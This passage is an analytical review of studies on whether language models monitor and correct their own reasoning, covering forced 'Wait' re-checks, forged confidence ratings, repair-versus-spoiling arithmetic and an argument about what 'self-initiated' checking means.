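The AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step received lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Comparing steps at the same position in the solution, Theron found values from 0.500 for Phi-4 to 0.561 for Llama. Guessing that later steps are more likely to be off track, without reading them, scored between 0.692 and 0.739.

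A state-gated trigger that relied on these percentages would almost never fire, so it would be nearly useless. But the result covers only the confidence that the models stated in words. Theron did not test the models' token probabilities, which might have separated the steps better, or their internal states, which may contain signs of an error that the percentages don't reflect. All four models are also small, at 7 to 15 billion parameters, and none was trained for long reasoning.

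In the second part of the study, Theron cut the solutions off just after the first wrong step, set both percentages to 95 in some versions and 10 in others, and had the model continue from there. Because the figures appear where the model's own would be, this amounts to forging a report of doubt. The trigger is informed, because Theron placed it at a known error, but it does not explain what went wrong.

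Compared with the 95 percent version, the forged doubt raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer in all four models, by 6.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama, 3.7 in Mistral-7B and 22.5 in Phi-4. In another condition, Theron added an instruction to re-examine the previous steps whenever confidence in the solution fell below 50 percent. This raised the repair rate further, to 38.0 percent in Qwen and 32.5 percent in Llama.

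A plain statement worked about as well without the instruction. When Theron left the original percentages in place and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" that named the faulty step, Qwen repaired 37.0 percent of the errors and Llama 35.2 percent. Adding the instruction to this sentence changed little, so telling a model to look for an error seems redundant once it has been told where the error is.

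Theron interprets these results as a separation between monitoring and control. The models' stated confidence does not reflect the error, but their behavior changes when someone else writes in the doubt. Some of the repairs may also be due to chance. When Qwen continued from the error with its own percentages, it still reached the right answer 21.4 percent of the time, presumably because each continuation takes a different path. Phi-4 did so only 3.0 percent of the time, which makes its 24.5 percent with forged doubt more impressive.

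### When raising doubt is worth the damage

Unlike Tsui, Theron also tested the trigger when there was no error. Forged doubt after a correct step made models abandon solutions that were going well. The table gives the results for the instruction to re-examine and the break-even precision calculated from them.

| Model | Right answer after a wrong step, 95% tag | Same, 10% tag | Right answer after a sound step, 95% tag | Same, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
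|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 20.5 |

Suppose that an outside monitor flags steps and that the software writes in doubt at every flag. Let p be the monitor's precision, meaning the share of its flags that fall on real errors. Let g be the gain in accuracy from raising doubt at a real error, and l the loss from raising it at a sound step. The average change in accuracy per flag is

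p × g − (1 − p) × l.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even precision:

p = l/(g + l).

For Qwen, g is 38.0 − 23.0 = 15.0 points and l is 89.8 − 84.0 = 5.8 points, so the break-even precision is 5.8/20.8, or about 28 percent. (Theron's 27.7 percent comes from unrounded figures.) With Qwen, the monitor can be wrong about seven flags in ten before it does more harm than good. For Llama, g is 15.9 and l is 22.8, so the break-even precision is 22.8/38.7, or about 59 percent. Llama gains slightly more than Qwen at real errors but loses nearly four times as much at sound steps. Phi-4's low threshold is less certain because its loss at sound steps was not statistically significant in this condition.

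The formula also applies to blind triggers. A blind trigger can't tell right from wrong, so its precision is the error rate at the places where it fires. With budget forcing, that is the model's error rate when it first tries to stop. On MATH500, s1-32B was right 93.0 percent of the time at that point, so about 7 percent of the insertions followed a wrong answer. That is far below the break-even precision of all four of Theron's models, yet "Wait" left s1-32B's accuracy unchanged, apparently because it did little damage to correct answers. The models and triggers differ, but the comparison suggests that "Wait" after a finished answer is a much milder intervention than a 10 percent rating in the middle of a solution.

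False alarms add up over a long solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, a solution whose first error is at step six has about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of reaching that step without an interruption.

### Whether a re-check is news of an error

The likelihood ratio that measures an outsider's knowledge can also measure what the model contributes. We keep the trigger the same and compare how often the model starts to re-check after a wrong step with how often it does so after a sound one. Theron detected re-checking by searching the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". Of 100 sampled matches, 94 were genuine re-checks.

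With forged doubt and the instruction to re-examine, the rates were almost equal:

| Model | Re-checked after a wrong step | Re-checked after a sound step | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.7% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% | 1.11 |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% | 1.24 |

A ratio near 1 means that the start of re-checking is almost no evidence of an error. Suppose half of the steps are wrong and Llama begins to re-check a step. The probability that the step is wrong rises from 50 to 50.2 percent. For Mistral, which has the highest ratio, it rises to about 55 percent. The models re-checked because of the rating and the rule, and would have done much the same if there had been no errors.

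These models do seem to have some ability to tell wrong steps from sound ones. With the same instruction but a 95 percent rating, Llama re-checked after 49.1 percent of wrong steps and Phi-4 after 17.0 percent, while no model re-checked after more than 4.5 percent of sound steps. Llama was therefore at least 10.9 times as likely to re-check after a wrong step as after a sound one, and Phi-4 at least 3.8 times. Some of this difference might reflect harder problems rather than the errors themselves, since the sound steps came from attempts that ended in the right answer. But it is hard to reconcile with a complete failure to monitor. The percentages these models write are almost useless for identifying their errors, but their re-checking is informative unless someone inserts a forged doubt strong enough to make them re-check sound and wrong steps alike.

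Kou and colleagues found a moderate ratio of true to false alarm rates when nobody else raised any doubt. They gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1 percent of the flawed beginnings and 19.9 percent of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.4. After one form of reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7 and 25.4 percent, a ratio of about 2.9. The trained model raised more false alarms, but its "wait" was also stronger evidence of an error. If half of the beginnings were flawed, a "wait" from this model would raise the probability of an error from 50 to 74 percent, at least for arithmetic slips like the ones planted.

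## Whether a forced re-check is a check or a second attempt

A model that re-checks may examine its existing answer, or it may solve the problem again and report the new result. A shopkeeper who doubts a total can look down the column for a mistake, or add the column again and compare the two totals. Both are checks, because what she does next depends on the first total. If she discards the first total and uses the second without comparing them, she has only made a second attempt and has learned nothing about the first.

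A second attempt of that kind is not monitoring, even if it is right more often than the first. The raspberry recount was both a second attempt and a check, because s1-32B counted the letters again from scratch and then compared the result with its first answer. A rise in average accuracy is harder to interpret, because either checks or second attempts can produce one.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

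It helps to count the answers that change in each direction. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong first answers that become right, and h the spoiling rate, the share of right first answers that become wrong. The gain in accuracy is then

(1 − p) × r − p × h.

Re-checking gains nothing when a model's initial accuracy p equals r/(r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Above that level, re-checking lowers accuracy. Accurate models therefore have little to gain unless they rarely change a right answer to a wrong one. For example, a model that starts with 90 right answers out of 100, corrects half of its errors and makes one right answer in twenty wrong gains only half a percentage point.

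### Changes of course in a million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million traces, enough for this accounting. They trained three small open models with reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. They saved copies of each model during training and had every copy attempt the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks the next token). All three models worked on MATH-500, the competition problems that Muennighoff and colleagues also used. The smallest model also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks aside to free a car.

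The researchers first looked for reasoning shifts that occurred without an added cue. A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had both a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and a real revision, such as a new method or a corrected hypothesis. Software searched for the phrases, and GPT-4o judged the revisions, with doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 18 of 20 test cases. A re-check that only confirms the answer does not count as a shift, so the study measures revisions rather than re-checking in general.

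Shifts appeared in 6.31 percent of traces and did not become more common with training. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.57 percent of the time, compared with 16.44 percent for traces without one. This gap is exaggerated because more than four in five of these shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On MATH-500 alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, and comparing traces on the same problem narrowed the gap to about 8 points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often (20.1 percent against 9.6), but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the problem.

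They also looked for a stricter kind of event, meant to capture sudden insight. An event qualified if earlier saved copies of the model had failed on a problem and rarely changed course on it, while a later copy did better when it changed course. For the smallest model at the highest temperature, between 0.45 and 2.80 percent of pairs of a problem and a saved copy qualified, depending on the thresholds.

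d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "generally harmful to accuracy", which is more than these comparisons can establish. People who have just seen a doctor are less healthy on average than people who have not, but the doctor is seldom the reason. If a model changes course mainly when an attempt is going badly, traces with shifts will be less accurate even if every shift helps a little.

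The shifts were also not entirely self-initiated. The standing instructions for crosswords required the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and the math instructions required it to repeat its steps if it found an error. The math instructions also limited the whole output to 750 tokens, which left little room to reconsider an answer.

### Forcing a second pass

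In the next experiment, the model answered each problem once and then again under the same settings, with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent over 320,000 pairs of answers. The answer changed from wrong to right in 50,574 pairs and from right to wrong in 23,500.

About 103,000 of the first answers were right and 217,000 wrong. The repair rate is therefore 50,574/217,000, or about 23 percent, and the spoiling rate is 23,500/103,000, also about 23 percent. At these rates, the gain would vanish at an initial accuracy of about 51 percent. The same calculation for the other main results gives very different rates:

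| Model and test | First-pass accuracy | Repair rate | Spoiling rate | Gain in points | Accuracy at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 | +8.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 55.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 | +6.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 37.1 | −4.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 7.2 | 62.0 | +0.5 | 10.4 |

Llama lost accuracy because it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. It also lost the most accuracy when Theron inserted doubt into correct steps. On crosswords, the cue led the smallest model to abandon 62 percent of its right answers, which would be unlikely if it had usefully inspected them.

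We can't assume that these rates apply to budget forcing. At the smallest model's rates, s1-32B would have lost nearly 20 points on MATH500, but "Wait" did not lower its score there.

It is unclear whether the model could see its first answer during the second pass. According to an appendix, the two passes differ only in the cue. Taken literally, this means that the first answer was absent, since including it would be another difference. On their conference poster, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro say they "generate once, append a reconsideration cue, and generate again", which could mean that they added the cue after the first answer and left that answer visible. If the first answer was absent, the second pass could not have been a check, whatever the cue told the model to do.

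Nor do they report a second pass without the cue, which would have shown how many answers change when a model simply tries again.

### What the changed answers show

We can predict part of the result of that missing comparison with arithmetic. If a model has the same chance q of solving a problem on each of two independent attempts, the chance that it fails and then succeeds is (1 − q) × q, which is also the chance that it succeeds and then fails. This holds for every problem, so two interchangeable attempts should produce equal numbers of repaired and spoiled answers on average.

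On MATH-500, repairs outnumbered spoiled answers by more than two to one. The attempts were therefore not interchangeable, and the cue made the second one better. (The 320,000 pairs come from only 500 problems, so they are less independent than the number suggests, but the imbalance is large.)

It does not follow that the model inspected its first answer. The cue also includes an instruction to think step by step, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro list a nearly identical phrase among prompts that draw out reasoning that models rarely produce on their own. Such a phrase could improve even a first attempt at a problem.

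A made-up example shows that this would be enough. Suppose that the model never has access to its first answer, and that 30 percent of the problems are easy and the rest are hard. Without the cue, the model solves 85 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. With the cue, it solves 92 percent of the easy ones and 19 percent of the hard ones.

| | Reported | Made-up model |
|---|---|---|
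| First-pass accuracy | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| Second-pass accuracy | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Repaired, as a share of all pairs | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| Spoiled, as a share of all pairs | 7.3 | 7.7 |

The made-up model comes within half a point of every reported figure. It keeps most of its right answers because most are on easy problems, which it would solve again. So a spoiling rate that is low relative to second-pass errors isn't evidence of checking either. The results are compatible with inspection, but they don't support it over a better second attempt.

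### The entropy gate

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also asked whether the cue helps more when the model is uncertain. They averaged the entropy of the token probabilities over each first attempt and separated the most uncertain fifth of attempts from the rest. They call this an entropy gate. A system that gave the cue only to the uncertain fifth would have a state-gated trigger, but in the main analysis the researchers gave it to every problem and sorted the results afterwards.

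On math, the cue raised accuracy from 19.7 to 35.1 percent on the uncertain fifth and from 35.9 to 41.8 percent on the rest, gains of about 15 and 6 points. Using the gate to apply the cue only to the uncertain fifth would therefore have gained more accuracy per unit of extra computation, but it would have given up about 60 percent of the total gain, because the other group is four times as large.

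Most of the difference between the groups follows from their starting accuracy. If both groups had the repair and spoiling rates of about 23 percent calculated above, the uncertain fifth would gain 14.2 points and the rest would gain 6.7, because the uncertain fifth has a larger share of wrong answers to repair and a smaller share of right ones to spoil. These predictions are close to the real gains, so the model may have been no better at re-checking its uncertain answers than the rest.

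A regression that controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right fits this explanation. In the smallest model, entropy had no detectable effect on whether the second answer to a math problem was right. In Llama, higher entropy went with slightly fewer right answers. However, a smaller test on the final copy of the smallest model, with 500 pairs for each of three cues, points the other way. In that test, each standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. The relationship was about as strong when the cue told the model to restart as when it told the model to go back and check each step.

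Even so, the gate provides some information about the first attempt. On math, a wrong first answer was about twice as likely as a right one to land in the most uncertain fifth, a likelihood ratio of about 2. An outside rule that used this would be doing a little monitoring, even if the model only made a fresh attempt in response. When the smallest model changed course on its own, it did not use its uncertainty this way. On math, each additional standard deviation of entropy was associated with 42 percent lower odds of a shift.

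### Trying again with and without a diagnosis

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a plain second attempt as a comparison in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not be copied from existing tests. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected.

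Of the 256 questions, 59 passed at first. The models then explained why each of the others had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0 to 44.1 percent. But the models replaced only failed questions, so the spoiling rate was zero by design and the pass rate could not fall. If each replacement had the same 23 percent chance of passing as the originals, the pass rate would have risen by about 18 points rather than 21. The 18-point estimate is rough because some models and tasks fail more often than others.

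The models' diagnoses did little to keep them from repeating the same kind of mistake. When a model was told only to replace the failed questions, 88.8 percent of the replacements that failed again did so in the same way as before. With the model's own keywords, explanation or instructions, the share was between 83.6 and 84.7 percent. A model that had identified its fault and acted on it should have repeated it much less often. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from chance rather than error detection.

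### Removing the earlier reasoning

A more direct way to separate checks from second attempts is to let a model continue from the same point with and without its earlier reasoning. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AhaPro* with rebus puzzles, which encode words in pictures and arrangements of letters. In one, the letters M and A appear inside a large E, giving "M-A-in-E", or Maine. The collection has 300 Chinese and 100 English puzzles.

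They first recorded how eleven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, revised their answers within a single trace, with no cue to reconsider. Whenever a model favored one answer and then kept reasoning, they compared that answer with the final one. Across all models, 115 answers went from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers, about the same rate as the small Qwen model under the forced cue, but changed only 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones.

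A low spoiling rate can come from good checking or from keeping the first answer whether or not it is right, and the models often kept it. Depending on the model, 33 to 67 percent of the traces in which it detected a conflict between its answer and the evidence contained no effective revision afterwards. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models in those traces monitored without effective control.

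For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues cut off traces from two Qwen models just after each model had detected such a conflict. In one condition, the model continued with all its earlier reasoning in view. In another, it had only the puzzle and a standardized summary of the evidence and the conflict.

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Wrong answer kept | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer spoiled |
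|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | In view | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | In view | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Both models gave up their wrong answers far more often without the earlier reasoning, and these differences are statistically significant. Removing it should have made little difference if continuing a trace were just a second attempt, so the earlier reasoning evidently affects what comes next.

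Seeing their earlier reasoning mostly led the models to keep their old answers, whether right or wrong. With the reasoning in view, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept 95 percent of its right answers and 57 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 39 points. Without it, the model reached the right answer again in 82 percent of cases and repeated 25 percent of its wrong answers, a gap of 57 points. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the gap was 39 points with the reasoning and 62 without. If the models had used their earlier reasoning to tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap should have been wider with the reasoning in view.

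When the models gave up a wrong answer, they also seldom reached the right one. The increases in repairs were not significant, and the extra spoiled answers offset much of the benefit. After spoiled answers are subtracted from repairs, Qwen 3.7 Plus gained five answers with the reasoning and seven without it. Qwen 3.8 Max gained one with the reasoning and lost two without it.

The experiment is a limited test of forced re-checks because it starts after the models have noticed a conflict, which is later than a blind "Wait" does. Removing the reasoning also shortened the text and replaced its contents with a summary, and either change could itself have affected the results. A more direct test of budget forcing would make the same comparison at the point where a model first tries to stop, with "Wait" added in both conditions.

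Guo and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize a right answer once they had one. From each cut-off point, they ran three independent continuations and had a fresh copy of the same model choose among the results. The continuations are repeated attempts, and choosing among them is a form of checking. With the earlier reasoning removed, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer in at least one continuation for 16 of the 60 puzzles it had got wrong, compared with 8 when the reasoning was in view. It then chose the right answer in only 10 of those 16 cases, one fewer than it had repaired with a single continuation. Qwen 3.8 Max found the right answer for 9 of 44 puzzles in both conditions and chose it every time.

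## The self-initiation condition and the argument built on it

Some forced re-checks, such as the raspberry recount, are real checks. The self-initiation condition still excludes the recount because the researchers' software started it. How much else the condition excludes depends on what "self-initiated" means.

### Five meanings of "self-initiated"

The term has at least five meanings, and a check can fit some of them without fitting the others:

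- A check is *unprompted* if no outside event sets it off. A cook who tastes her soup because it crosses her mind that she may have salted it twice meets this requirement. A cook who tastes it because a guest asks about the salt does not.
- A check is *state-timed* if its timing depends on the state of the system doing the checking. A woman with diabetes who measures her blood sugar when she feels shaky meets this requirement, but not if she measures it at eight every morning.
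- A check is *self-steered* if the system decides what course the check takes and when it ends. Someone rereading her own letter does this. A patient having an eye test does not. She reports how well she sees, but the optician picks each lens and decides when to stop.
- A system is *on standby* if it is ready to step in whenever something goes wrong, whether or not anything does. A pianist who would recover from a slip is on standby even during a flawless performance. An author who has posted her manuscript and forgotten about it is not.
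- A habit of checking is *home-grown* if nobody instilled it from outside. A child who starts going over her sums after twice miscounting her own change has a home-grown habit, unlike a child whose teacher drilled her in it.

Some people with diabetes wear a sensor that sounds an alarm when their blood sugar drops. The check that follows is state-timed, but the alarm prompts it. Climbers who double-check their equipment before every climb, however confident they feel, do so unprompted, but the timing doesn't depend on any sign of trouble.

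Taken literally, the self-initiation condition is met by hardly any check, because something outside the system almost always prompts it. The cook may have thought of the salt because she saw the jar. A usable version of the condition would count an outside event as a prompt only if it works as a request or signal to check. It would also need a boundary between the system and its surroundings. If the sensor is part of the patient, then nothing outside her raised the alarm. Similarly, software that reads a model's uncertainty and makes the model check again could be counted as part of the system.

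"State-timed" also needs a narrower definition. Budget forcing triggers a check when the model produces the end-of-thinking marker, which depends on the model's state but appears after both right and wrong answers. From here on, a check counts as state-timed only if its timing depends on some sign of how well the task is going.

Most human checking would fail the home-grown requirement, since people learn to check from parents, teachers and employers. Language models would fail it too, since outsiders can train them to write a word like "Wait" and then train them to stop. Kou and colleagues trained a small math model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word no longer appeared in a sample of about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

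In the study by Kou and colleagues, the closest case to a model developing "wait" on its own is a model trained by reinforcement learning. Its base model had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin a self-correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model. Even if it was not, it developed through a training program that people designed.

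Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, face the same difficulty with AI agents that direct their own learning. They want to call such learning intrinsic to the agent, and they ask in a footnote whether it can be intrinsic if a human programmed or instructed the agent to reflect. They answer that it depends on who controls the learning while it happens. By that test, learning that the agent controls is intrinsic even if the agent's habit of reflecting came from a human.

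Self-steering comes in degrees. Liu and van der Schaar give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of what it can do and uses this to choose its next task, but it works through the same learning loop for every task and can't change the loop. Liu and van der Schaar therefore treat control as something that people and agents can share.

### A pilot, a thermostat and a proofreader

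Suppose a bell rings in a cockpit every half hour and the pilot runs through a checklist. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold. An editor tells a proofreader to read a page again.

| | Pilot | Thermostat | Proofreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | No | Only if the room is part of the system | No |
| State-timed | No | Yes | No |
| Self-steered | Partly | Only the ending | Yes |
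| On standby | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Home-grown | No | No | No |

The pilot only partly steers the check, because she judges each item but the list fixes their order. She is on standby because she would not wait for the bell if an engine caught fire. If the bell instead sounded when an engine overheated, her check would be state-timed, provided that she and the aircraft count as one system.

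The thermostat starts its own interventions, times them by what it measures and ends them, but it is a poor example of self-monitoring. It measures the room and cannot detect that its own reading is wrong. If its sensor were stuck at 15 degrees, it would heat the room all night. A system can therefore do all three things without monitoring itself.

The proofreader has the weakest record of the three. Yet if she finds a misprint on the second reading, she learns that her first reading missed it and can slow down in response. This fits the definitions of monitoring and control taken from Nelson and Narens, although she would not have looked again without the editor. Someone who holds that checks must be unprompted has to say that she did not monitor herself, and there are many more cases like hers among people who check only when prompted.

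### Timing and feedback in control engineering

A feedback controller measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. When it does this is a separate design choice, and control engineers have precise terms for the options. *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) describes the classical arrangement as time-triggered, meaning that the controller measures and acts at regular intervals whatever state the system is in. *Event-Triggered and Self-Triggered Control* (Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada, 2015) covers the two main alternatives.

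A time-triggered controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees, for example, might read the thermometer every ten minutes and set the heater according to how far the room is below that temperature.

An event-triggered controller acts when a condition on the system's state becomes true. A simple rule is to reset the heater whenever

|T(now) − T(last)| > 0.5,

where T(now) is the current temperature and T(last) is the temperature at the last reset. While the room stays within half a degree of that value, the controller leaves the heater alone. Something still has to keep watching the thermometer, or the controller could not tell when the condition had become true.

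A self-triggered controller does without the constant watching. At each reading, it calculates when the next one is due. If the room must stay above 19 degrees and can lose at most 3 degrees an hour, the controller can safely wait

(T(now) − 19) / 3 hours.

At 20.5 degrees it can wait half an hour, and at 19.5 degrees only ten minutes. In between it measures nothing.

The time-triggered controller takes its timing from a clock, but it still uses feedback. Suppose someone opens a window and the temperature falls by 5 degrees. If the controller corrects four fifths of each measured shortfall before the next reading, the shortfall drops to 1 degree and then to 0.2. A timer that runs the heater for ten minutes every hour also follows a clock, but it has no thermometer. Unlike the controller, it works without monitoring, so it does the same thing whether the window is open or shut.

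Outside timing has drawbacks. If the window opens a minute after a reading, a clock-driven controller doesn't detect it until the next one, and it takes unnecessary readings when nothing has changed. These are reasons to prefer a different schedule, but they give no reason to doubt that the controller uses information about the room.

In this vocabulary, budget forcing is close to time-triggered, because the timing of the check carries no information about errors. A state-gated trigger is event-triggered, and a rule outside the model does the monitoring. Heemels and colleagues propose combining the two, so that the controller evaluates a condition at regular intervals and acts only if the condition holds. A successful forced re-check has the same structure. The software makes the model re-check every answer, and the model changes the answer only if it finds something wrong.

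The word "self" can also mislead, as the engineering term "self-triggered" shows. A self-triggered controller schedules its own readings, so nobody prompts it, but it may not have detected the open window when a reading falls due. An event-triggered controller, by contrast, starts acting in response to a measurement. Similarly, a model that re-checks without a prompt may have detected something first, or it may simply have a habit of re-checking at certain points in a solution. Only in the first case would monitoring have taken place before the re-check.

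### The argument

One could use the self-initiation condition to argue that language models do not monitor themselves even when nobody forces them to re-check:

1. Something outside the model starts a forced re-check.
2. A process is self-monitoring only if the system itself starts and regulates it.
3. So a forced re-check is not self-monitoring.
4. Spontaneous re-checking is the same process as forced re-checking.
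5. So spontaneous re-checking is not self-monitoring either.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different authors make for different purposes. None of the authors discussed here argues for all of it.

The second step is the self-initiation condition. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, come fairly close to it. They criticize systems in which a model writes an answer and then verifies or refines it, because these systems leave out the monitoring that determines "when and how reasoning should begin". They suggest that this omission helps explain why models that commit early to a poor approach rarely recover and lose roughly 20 percent in accuracy. However, the monitoring they have in mind mostly comes before the first attempt, when a person would judge how hard the task is and choose a strategy. They also argue that the systems lack something useful,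 which is a weaker claim than that verification without it is not monitoring.

Weatherhead and colleagues judge reflection by an explicitly functional standard. A model would meet it if its revisions reliably fixed the faults it had identified, even if the researchers had asked for the revisions. Their conclusion also seems to support the self-initiation condition, because they say that the reflection of current models lacks evidence of active, goal-driven monitoring, and that models will need outside structure until such mechanisms exist "in the model itself". But they reached that conclusion because the models kept repeating the same kinds of mistake.

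Other accounts of metacognition don't include the condition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, defines error monitoring as the ability to notice when errors are made, but doesn't specify who has to initiate this. Liu and van der Schaar's definition of metacognitive learning likewise doesn't specify whether the agent or a human-designed mechanism does the monitoring and planning. They think the agent should do more of it because fixed mechanisms fail when tasks change, not because outside control would stop it from being metacognition.

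*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes a prompted case. It divides metacognition into initiation, reasoning and termination, and gives three examples, two of which start from a player's own state. In one, a player of the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe", notices that the word is uncommon yet feels familiar, and concludes that it was probably a past answer. In the other, a chess player runs out of memorized moves and starts to compare the options.

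The third example is a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. Its instructor then tells it to improve. The robot recalls what it did, finds that it kept closing the door only to open it again, and learns to leave it open. Laird and colleagues call this metacognition even though the instructor's remark started it. They require only that information about the agent's own thinking reach its working memory for metacognition to begin, and they allow that information to come from outside. The example doesn't quite settle the matter for budget forcing, because the robot learned from the remark that it had done badly, while an automatic "Wait" gives the model no information about how it has done.

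### In what sense the processes are the same

The way language models work makes part of the fourth step exactly true, though the step sounds like the weakest because a model that doubts its answer seems to be in a different condition from one that someone has interrupted. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while our memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval we can read the board and add one word, so anything we want to carry over has to be on the board.

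A language model is in a similar position, since it computes each new token from the text so far. The network builds up a complicated internal state as it processes the text, but it could recompute all of this state from the text alone.

Suppose someone slips into the room between two intervals and writes "Wait" on the board. When we next look, the board is just as it would be if we had written the word ourselves. Similarly, for a model, a given text followed by "Wait" has the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities, whether the model or the software supplied the word. The process from "Wait" onward is therefore exactly the same in both cases.

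In a spontaneous re-check, the network's own computation on the text so far produces "Wait", whereas in a forced one, the same kind of computation produces the end-of-thinking marker, which the software replaces with "Wait". The word also tends to follow different text in the two cases, because a model writes it only where the preceding text makes it likely enough, while budget forcing inserts it wherever the model would have stopped thinking.

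### Why the conclusion does not follow

If the self-initiation condition concerns how a re-check starts, we can't infer that two re-checks deserve the same verdict because they use the same process. Similarly, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A burn from a sunlamp isn't sunburn, even if no doctor could tell the difference, but that doesn't mean the burns people get on the beach aren't sunburn either.

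Forced and spontaneous re-checks are related in the same way. According to the second step of the argument, a forced re-check is disqualified because something outside the model started it. A spontaneous re-check, by definition, has no outside trigger. The disqualification depends on this one difference, so it doesn't carry over to spontaneous re-checks, however similar the two are once they have started.

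A defender could add that if two episodes are the same process, then either both are self-monitoring or neither is. Together with the self-initiation condition, this rules out far too much. Suppose the proofreader sometimes rereads a page because her editor tells her to and sometimes because she decides to, and she does the same thing each time. The condition excludes the rereading her editor ordered, so the added principle would also exclude the rereading she decided on herself. No kind of check would be self-monitoring if someone else could also have prompted it.

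The condition may instead require that the model steer the check itself. If so, the argument fails at an earlier step, because the model carries out a forced re-check and so largely meets that requirement. The model doesn't fully control when the re-check ends, since the software can refuse to let it stop again. If an experimenter inserted "Wait" only once and accepted the next end-of-thinking marker, the model would control the ending too.

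If the model has to be on standby, the two cases don't differ in a way that could support the argument, because the same model is equally ready to intervene in both. The raspberry trace does suggest that this readiness has gaps, since s1-32B left its miscount uncorrected. But that evidence comes from the model's behavior before the insertion, and the software's ability to force a re-check afterward adds nothing to it.

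If the self-initiation condition requires the habit to originate with the model rather than in training, both kinds of re-checking fail it, because developers trained the model to produce both. The conclusion is then true, but the argument no longer depends on the forced re-check. Anyone who believes that training disqualifies a habit can reach the conclusion without blocking an end-of-thinking marker, but must also disqualify the pilot's habit of using her checklist.

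The argument is stronger if checks must be state-timed and the fourth step covers the start of a re-check as well as the rest of it. The claim would then be that a model produces its own "wait" because the training text contained the word at such points, and that this "wait" is no more a response to a sign of error than an inserted one is. If that is so, spontaneous re-checks fail the requirement just as forced ones do. But the whole argument then depends on the fourth step, which the forcing experiments can't establish because the software supplied the word. Establishing it would require evidence about what makes a model re-check when nobody intervenes.

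### The evidential version

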